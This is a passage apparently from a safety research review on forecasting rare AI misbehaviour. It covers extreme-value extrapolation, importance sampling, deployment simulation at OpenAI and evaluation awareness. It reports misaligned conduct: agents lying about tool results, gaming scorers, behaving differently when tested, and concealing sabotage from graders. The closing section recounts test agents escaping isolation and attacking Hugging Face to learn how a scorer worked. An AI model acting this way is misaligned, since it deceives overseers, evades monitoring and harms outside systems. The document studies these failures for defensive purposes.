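One way to measure the probability of a harmful response is to sample many responses and count the harmful ones. Another is to choose one specific harmful response in advance and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of its text. The second method needs less compute, only a single pass through the model, and can detect a chance of one in a billion, but it misses every other way of doing the same harm. Jones and colleagues mostly used that method.

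### Extending a line beyond the tests

Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. A larger deployment will probably include some that are worse than anything in the tests. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse in five steps:

1. They draw a sample of test queries, for example 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
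2. They convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* but spreads out the very small values.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, they estimate the share of all queries that would score higher. For the top score out of 1,000, this is about one in 1,000.
4. They fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share on the other.
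5. They extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of only three families of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, which gives a nearly straight line at the top end. They support this assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and by the data, which often fall roughly on a straight line.

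Let *S(ψ)* be the share of queries that score above *ψ*. The fitted line is

*log S(ψ) = aψ + b*

where *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let *Q(n)* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Then *S(Q(n))* = 1/*n*, which gives

*−log n = a Q(n) + b*, and so *Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a*

Converting the score back into a probability *p(n)* gives

*−log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)*

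Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the negative logarithm of the probability by the same fraction.

Suppose the company finds that the top 1 per cent of its test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 per cent at least one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold reduction in the percentage multiplies it by two thirds.

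| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Negative logarithm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.00 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.00 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.67 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | 1.78 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 1.19 | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7 per cent. If the company had run each of its 1,000 test queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures.

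The same line gives two other forecasts. One is how often a query's elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold, which here would be about one query in 2.6 million for a threshold of 10 per cent. The other is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when each query runs once. If the line also holds for the less risky queries, that chance is about 12 per cent for 100,000 queries. The worst single query is expected to have a probability of only about 1.7 per cent, but the smaller risks from the other queries add up.

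### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared it with a simpler forecast, a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest ones.

The extreme-value forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average, and the company couldn't tell from a single forecast whether it was one of these. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude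 but barely improved the baseline.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Even a perfect estimate of the one-in-*n* probability would be too low about 63 per cent of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it. The extreme-value method therefore tended to overestimate the risk in these tests.

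The results on misaligned actions are closer to the company's problem because in these experiments the researchers varied the situation itself. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job) and combined them with multiple-choice questions. Each question offered one acceptable action and one that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model or important information elsewhere. They then forecast the highest probability, across all the prompts, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the bad option.

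The average error was 0.05 on the ordinary scale from zero to one, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the harder cases, where no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Forecasts of how many prompts would make the model prefer the bad option were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the baseline. But when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

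This is encouraging evidence that the tendency towards bad choices varies in a regular way across situations. But the model was only choosing between two written options, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about questionnaires apply here too. Jones and colleagues partly acknowledge this.

### Reducing the number of samples

The company's agent can usually do harm in many ways, so the company would need to measure by repeated sampling, which takes more compute. Angell and colleagues reduced the computation with importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the copy produces a harmful response 1,000 times as often as the original, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 samples were enough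 to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to a whole type of task. Renaming a tool similarly changed behaviour in *PropensityBench*. The researchers could still forecast the worst case among unseen queries from estimates for 30 per cent of their reworded requests. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the unseen queries were similar to ones they had already measured. A company that gives its agent a new kind of work would not have estimates for such similar queries.

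### Why the line can be too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real conversations. They used prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

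This was a demanding test, since the researchers fitted each line to results from only 44 prompts and reported each model's worst deployment size. It also covered only one behaviour. Still, it shows that the method, which erred on the side of caution in the original study, does not do so for every kind of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. The first is chance, because ten points drawn from a small sample can give the wrong slope. The standard way of plotting those points also tends to make forecasts slightly too high. The second is that the true relationship may be a curve. If risk rises faster than the line at the top end, the forecast will be too low, and if it levels off, too high. The most serious is a rare kind of query that the tests miss. The line then fits only the ordinary queries, while the worst case comes from the rare ones.

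If a share *ε* of all queries is of the rare kind, the chance that *m* tests miss it and *N* deployed queries include it is approximately

*e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))*

Suppose one task in 100,000 gives the company's agent emergency access to the payment system. With 1,000 tests and a million real tasks, there is a 99 per cent chance that no test includes such a task but at least one real task does. The tests would then contain no information about what the agent does with emergency access, so a better forecasting formula would not help. The company would have to think of such tasks and test them on purpose, and hazard analysis can help with that.

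Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until the line fits. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about three.

A better score could be misleading, as with Anthropic's training against blackmail. In the researchers' first attempt on those prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but only because the models had largely stopped working. Most of the replies the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. Training against the forecast would be even riskier with an untrusted model, which might learn to look predictable only where its developers measure it.

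### What a strategic model does to the forecast

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest approximating this by drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. That may be good enough for a model that fails by accident, as long as its users and its work don't change much.

The assumption fails for a hostile agent that recognises every test. Like its clean test record, its ten highest scores match those of a well-intentioned agent, so its forecast does too.

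The method also needs the chance of failure to rise gradually, so that tests include near misses. A careless agent might have a one in a million chance of exposing customer data in one task, one in 10,000 in a slightly more confusing task, and 1 per cent in a very confusing one. The method can extrapolate from this rise. A strategic agent's chance of misbehaving might instead stay near zero until it became confident that an opportunity was real, then jump to nearly one, so the tests would show no trend to extrapolate.

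Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for large deployments, two collections of tasks can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference while their worst-case scores differ by any amount. The company therefore can't reassure itself just by checking that its test tasks hardly differ from its real tasks. In the paper's construction, only about two tasks in the deployment score much higher than the rest. Two tasks in a million barely affect any average, but they may give a hostile agent all the real opportunities it needs.

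The method still has some value against a model that is not perfectly careful. Suppose a hostile agent occasionally mistakes a test for real work, and so has a one in a million chance of misbehaving in each of 1,000 tests. The company would almost certainly see no misbehavior if it ran each test once, but it could detect the tendency in the same 1,000 tests by calculating the elicitation probabilities directly.

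To estimate how often these rare failures occur, forecasters would have to know what the harmful response looks like or rely on another AI model to judge the responses. Angell and colleagues warn that a strong enough misaligned system could misbehave in ways that such a judge misses.

### Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour

Even an accurate forecast gives the company only a level of risk. It doesn't identify which task is dangerous or what the agent would do in it. A predictor of dangerous situations has to learn from examples of failure, and there are few of these when failures are very rare.

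Researchers can easily make a model misbehave by instructing it to, but the result may look nothing like the misbehaviour that would occur naturally. It is harder to find the transcripts the model would be most likely to produce if the behaviour occurred without such instructions. If *p(y)* is the model's probability of producing transcript *y*, and *p(S)* is the total probability of all transcripts that show the behaviour, the aim is to draw each of those transcripts with probability *p(y)/p(S)*. Researchers can do this exactly by sampling from the model as usual and keeping only the transcripts that show the behaviour, but if the behaviour has a probability of one in 100,000, each example takes about 100,000 attempts.

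In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well methods that use less computation work. They needed to know the true probabilities for comparison, so they chose a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and sampled 50 million short responses to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total. They labelled every response for seven behaviours that a simple text search can find, such as swearing, using a Chinese character, or mentioning goblins. From these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

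Each method receives the model and a yes-or-no check for the behaviour, and has to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10 per cent of its responses. The researchers count how many times the method runs the model to do this. They score the sampler on coverage (whether it can produce the full range of real examples) and realism (whether the original model might plausibly write the sampler's examples).

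No method both used little compute and produced outputs faithful to the real examples. The methods that used little compute, such as having another AI model write many possible instructions and choosing the best, stopped improving much after about 100,000 runs of the model. For a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged", the real examples of swearing were mostly ordinary definitions containing a swear word. The best method for choosing instructions instead led the model to swear at the user, and a method that alters the model's internal activity produced near-gibberish.

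The most faithful samplers mostly came from the simplest training method. The researchers collected real examples by ordinary sampling, then continued training the model on them (fine-tuning). This overtook the methods that use less compute after about a million runs and kept improving. Several more sophisticated training methods from earlier research were no better, except for one that had a slight and uncertain lead in realism at its largest budget.

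Those methods are meant to save effort by learning from the sampler's own responses as it improves, but they can't start improving until the sampler produces some examples of the behaviour. On the eight rarest tasks, the original model shows the behaviour less than once in 10,000 responses, so these methods often found little or nothing to learn from. A yes-or-no check also doesn't show whether the responses are getting closer to the behaviour. Fine-tuning avoids part of this problem because every example it uses is genuine, but someone has to find those examples first. A million samples would contain about ten examples of a one-in-100,000 behaviour anyway, and probably none of a one-in-ten-million behaviour.

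These results also qualify the efficiency gains that Angell and colleagues reported, because importance sampling works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. When Xun and colleagues used their samplers to estimate how common each behaviour was, the best fine-tuned samplers were off by a factor of about four on average, and the best of those that needed less compute were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90. Samplers far from the true distribution mostly underestimated how common a behaviour was, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Altering internal activity, as Angell and colleagues did, worked every time for some behaviours and never for others, including the goblin behaviour.

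The methods that use less compute also did poorly on two models with about 30 billion parameters. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark when tested on two behaviours that only an AI judge could recognise, even though neither was especially rare. One of these behaviours was falsely claiming to have a human body. The methods did worse partly because the responses were longer, which gives a sampler more chances to depart from what the model would write. This problem could be greater for an agent's record of a day's work, which would be even longer.

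The same approach could in principle search for situations as well as responses. Xun and colleagues note that a sampler could draw a simulated user's prompts together with the model's replies, so that its examples would show which prompts trigger a behaviour. A company could then train its predictor on failures that its tests were too small to reveal. However, the examples would include only failures that the agent shows in simulation, and a sampler with poor coverage could miss some kinds of failure without any sign that it had done so.

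## Real traffic: forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of ChatGPT's misbehavior with what happened after release, a stricter test than the larger sets of prompts used to check the forecasts in the previous section. In its method, called deployment simulation, researchers replay real conversations with an unreleased model, forecast how often the model will misbehave, and then count how often it actually does after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is a shorter version for general readers.

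### How the simulation works

Suppose one model is in use and its successor is nearly ready. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. The researchers add any important ones to their list.
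4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the list, another AI model grades the replies using fixed instructions. The share of replies that show the behaviour is the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
5. After release, the same graders assess the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

A replay samples each kind of conversation about as often as it occurs in real use, so it measures the rate of misbehaviour directly, unlike the regression in *Propensity Inference*.

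Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, covering both disallowed content, such as hate speech, and misaligned actions, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

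The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers registered them before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they ran the simulation retrospectively.

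### What the forecasts got right

Before a release, a developer most needs to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's older method reruns difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and compares the new model's results with the old one's. It covers only nine of the categories, all disallowed content. Across the three releases, real rates in these categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older method in seven.

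The older method did badly partly because of extremist content, which accounts for three of its six misses. Its prompts never led any of the models to produce such content, so it predicted no change each time. The two methods did about equally well on the 14 smaller changes, with the simulation right on eight and the older method on nine.

The simulation also gives a rate, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts can provide only with further assumptions. Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

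The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who knew the previous model's rates could also achieve a high one. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and they mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

A better test is whether the simulation predicted the changes. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

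| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
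| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer who saw that forecast in time could have delayed the release or retrained the model.

### What the forecasts got wrong

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also predicted that the behaviour would be much rarer than in GPT-5.2, when in fact it was three times as common. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

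The errors also tended to be underestimates, which is the dangerous direction. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. They covered calculator hacking, made-up facts, extremist content, encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally, and claiming first-hand experience of the physical world. A company that would accept a rate of at most 50 per 100,000 shouldn't be reassured by a forecast of 40, because the true rate could be more than twice as high.

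Overall, the simulation failed to beat the assumption that nothing would change. The researchers had registered the prediction that it would. To score a forecast rate *p* against *K* cases of a behaviour in *N* real replies, they used

*−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N*

where a lower score is better. The score is worse the more surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the simulation about two times in three (*p* = 0.66).

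Common behaviours have the most influence on this average. The simulation lost about as much on made-up facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less, because there the old rate was still nearly right and the simulation added errors of its own.

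Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer can't choose the better method for each one. Averaging the two forecasts might reduce the error, though the paper doesn't test this.

Even the comparison with the difficult prompts is weaker than the blind results suggested. Under the registered analysis, the simulation gave better rates in eight of nine categories. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake that had handicapped the older method, and correcting it reduced the number to six. The advantage is now barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues say it should no longer count as a confirmed prediction. They also corrected a copying error that had favoured the simulation over the no-change forecast. Few evaluations of AI models can be corrected in this way, because most don't include a number that can be checked against later events.

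### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on its own users' conversations. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the simulated environment or from chance, because the model and the conversations are of the same kind. The total error is the product of two ratios:

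*forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)*

The first ratio measures the effect of changes in use, and the second measures the effect of the environment. If one is too high and the other too low, their errors partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was in the software that ran the model, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search gives different results a month later and a model may behave differently when a search fails.

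This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. However, the estimate of 2.5 comes from a single release in which people kept using ChatGPT in much the same way. It doesn't show how large the error would be if the new model could do something the old one couldn't.

Real rates also change over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones would have been better. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, and again warned that drift in both user traffic and its own processing made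 the estimates imperfect.

### Whether models notice the replay

A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. A replayed conversation begins with a real person's words, so it should contain few clues that it is a test. The researchers measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
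| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included programming problems, mathematics problems and tests for scheming. Most had obvious clues in their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution". When the second copy mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

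These results support the method for chat, but they don't show that a model could never detect a replay. The second copy judged each transcript on its own and looked for signs of a test. A model that had learned the quirks of OpenAI's simulation might do better. The comparison also used ordinary conversations, where a reply can rarely do much damage, and UK AISI found with its replayed tasks that realism is easier to achieve when less is at stake.

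Models also differ in how often they say they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The later model may have noticed fewer tests, or noticed just as many and mentioned them less often.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling an agent only that it was in a test didn't significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose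 substantially improved its results, and telling it a false one made them worse.

A small experiment on a newer model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the share of runs with cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line revealed both that the environment was a test and what the test was for, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

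Together, the two studies suggest that a company can't correct its test results by assuming that its agent always behaves better in tests, or always worse. It would have to measure the difference for each model, and replaying real work is one way to do that.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Chat is the easy case because the new model only has to write a reply. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other systems, and one job may involve hundreds of these actions. If the company let an unreleased agent repeat last month's jobs on its live systems, the agent could leak data or break something. Cutting the agent off from those systems would avoid that risk, but the agent would soon find that nothing worked.

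Williams and colleagues used another language model to play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the response that the real system would probably have given. They tested the approach on about 120,000 jobs from OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original job, so that the same command gets the same answer
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can safely run many commands
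- a database of past commands and responses
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

They then showed a separate model, based on GPT-5.4, pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's jobs with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

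This result is useful for addressing the safe-to-dangerous shift because the agent appears to have real files, colleagues and a network, but can't damage any of them. If the agent can't tell the difference, the company learns something about how it behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences. But the 49.5 per cent figure depends on the judge, GPT-5.4, and a more capable agent might notice inconsistencies that GPT-5.4 missed. An agent can also test its surroundings by running a command and checking the output, whereas the judge could only read the finished record.

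The replays forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of agent behaviour. The paper doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release, so the strongest evidence for the method still comes from chat. OpenAI reported that the next model, GPT-5.6, tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work, though still at low rates.

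Such rates can differ widely from one group of users to another. In an outside study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success in 1.8 per cent and weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1 per cent and zero. The two collections differ in their users, tasks and models, so the reason for the gap is unclear. A company that used the public figures for its own agent could be wrong by a factor of nearly 20 or more, so it has good reason to replay its own records.

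### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors have no access to a developer's private conversations, so the OpenAI team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each new model.

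The forecasts were still informative, but less accurate than those using OpenAI's recent conversations: they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. They also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although the conversations in the collection were with models that didn't show this behavior.

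The forecasts were much less reliable for behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five models and found errors in six such categories about 37 times as large as in the rest. Two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. Replaying such short conversations cannot show how an agent handles a day's work on payment software.

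Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake. Hiding the reasoning made forecasts of misaligned behaviour only somewhat worse overall, but forecast errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies. They used an OpenAI model to judge the models' responses to 10,000 of the public prompts, without giving it a fixed list of misbehaviours. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios, while most of the public prompts are mundane.

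One explanation for the agreement is that a model's everyday behaviour indicates how it would act when much is at stake. That would help a predictor greatly, since records of everyday behaviour are plentiful. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that Petri's overall scores may themselves depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement would tell us little about dangerous situations. They don't know which explanation is right. The judge may also give higher scores to models from its own company, and repeating the comparison with a different OpenAI model as judge doesn't rule that out.

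### Finding misbehaviour from users' reactions

A grader can only count behaviour that somebody has already described. During the period it studied, the team found one new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated audit would have found it in a simulation before release, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies, or 20 of the 700,000 it examined. This assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only example so far that supports the assumption.

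Users' reactions can also help identify misaligned behavior. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI judges to look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then determine whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The judges worked without a list of faults and later grouped their findings into common themes.

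In one case, a user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a program that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it and lost all the data. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Both faults would have been hard to recognise from ChatGPT's reply alone.

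In a test with cases labelled by human experts, GPT-5 as the judge found more of the real problems than two older, less capable models and estimated their severity more accurately. The method still depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, or at least becoming unhappy, so it's less likely to find faults that please the user, such as flattery, or faults that take effect long after the conversation ends. It also works only once the model is in use, so somebody has already suffered the first failures.

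For a company with a coding agent, the closest equivalent to a user's mood might be a colleague undoing the agent's work or repeating an instruction. Each case could give the company a new item for its graders and a clue to what makes a task risky. The spreadsheet case, for example, combines an ambiguous request with an irreversible action. The company could search its records for other tasks with both features and review them before the next agent starts.

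### From rates to dangerous situations

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a behaviour will occur across all ordinary use, not which tasks are dangerous. In the worked example, the company could not have used even a perfect forecast of ten attempts in a million tasks to choose which 50,900 tasks to review. The forecast would mainly help it decide whether to deploy the agent and judge whether the next agent is likely to need more reviewers.

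The company could also use the replays to train a predictor of misbehaviour. It could record the features of each replayed task, such as the agent's permissions and the clarity of the instructions, and train the predictor to identify the tasks in which the new agent misbehaved. It could then freeze the predictor's estimates and check after release whether misbehaviour was more common in the flagged tasks than in a random selection. Williams and colleagues didn't try this, but their procedure of freezing a forecast and checking it later would suit it well.

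How well a replay worked would depend on how common the misbehaviour was. At calculator hacking's rate of 35 per 100,000, a replay of 200,000 tasks would give about 70 examples, which might be enough to find a strong pattern. At the company's rate of one attempt in 100,000 tasks, it would give about two, with a 14 per cent chance of none. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance would be about 10 per cent. They suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for this, as in the statistical methods for rare failures.

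Counting also treats all cases in a category alike. The company would care far more about one leak of its customer database than about a thousand needless requests for confirmation, so it would still have to estimate separately how much harm each case could do.

A more serious weakness is that the same graders produce both the forecast and the count after release. If they can't recognise a kind of misbehaviour, they will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. For deception, the graders rely heavily on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less clearly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. If an agent concealed its sabotage well, the forecast and measured rates could both be zero, so agreement between them is not evidence against scheming.

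The method also needs past work that resembles the future work. OpenAI lists new tools, major product changes and world events as reasons old conversations might not match new ones, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden increases in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. When a company first gives its agent a new kind of work, such as the payment software, it could start with narrow permissions and close review while it builds up the records a later forecast would need.

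## Incidents and outside reviews: how advance judgements of safety held up

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI went beyond their exercises and acted on real computer systems. These incidents make it possible to compare what the testers expected with what the agents did. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes forecasting how dangerous these tests would be, so any claim about what a predictor would have flagged is made in hindsight.

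On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the largest of the incidents, patterns across the industry, and how to anticipate such incidents better. He argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). According to the news site The Decoder, METR had already proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the motives behind them. A predictor would need the log for examples, and the motives to work out which other situations might lead to the same behaviour.

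*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, asked at the hearing why a company shouldn't have to pay for the damage its systems cause. Such a liability rule would give developers a financial reason to predict damage, but they would still need a method for doing so.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

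The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, as proof. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran them on these tasks with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and OpenAI had tested this isolation beforehand.

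The agents still found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers.

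Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They had already worked out the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and the attack could not have improved their results.

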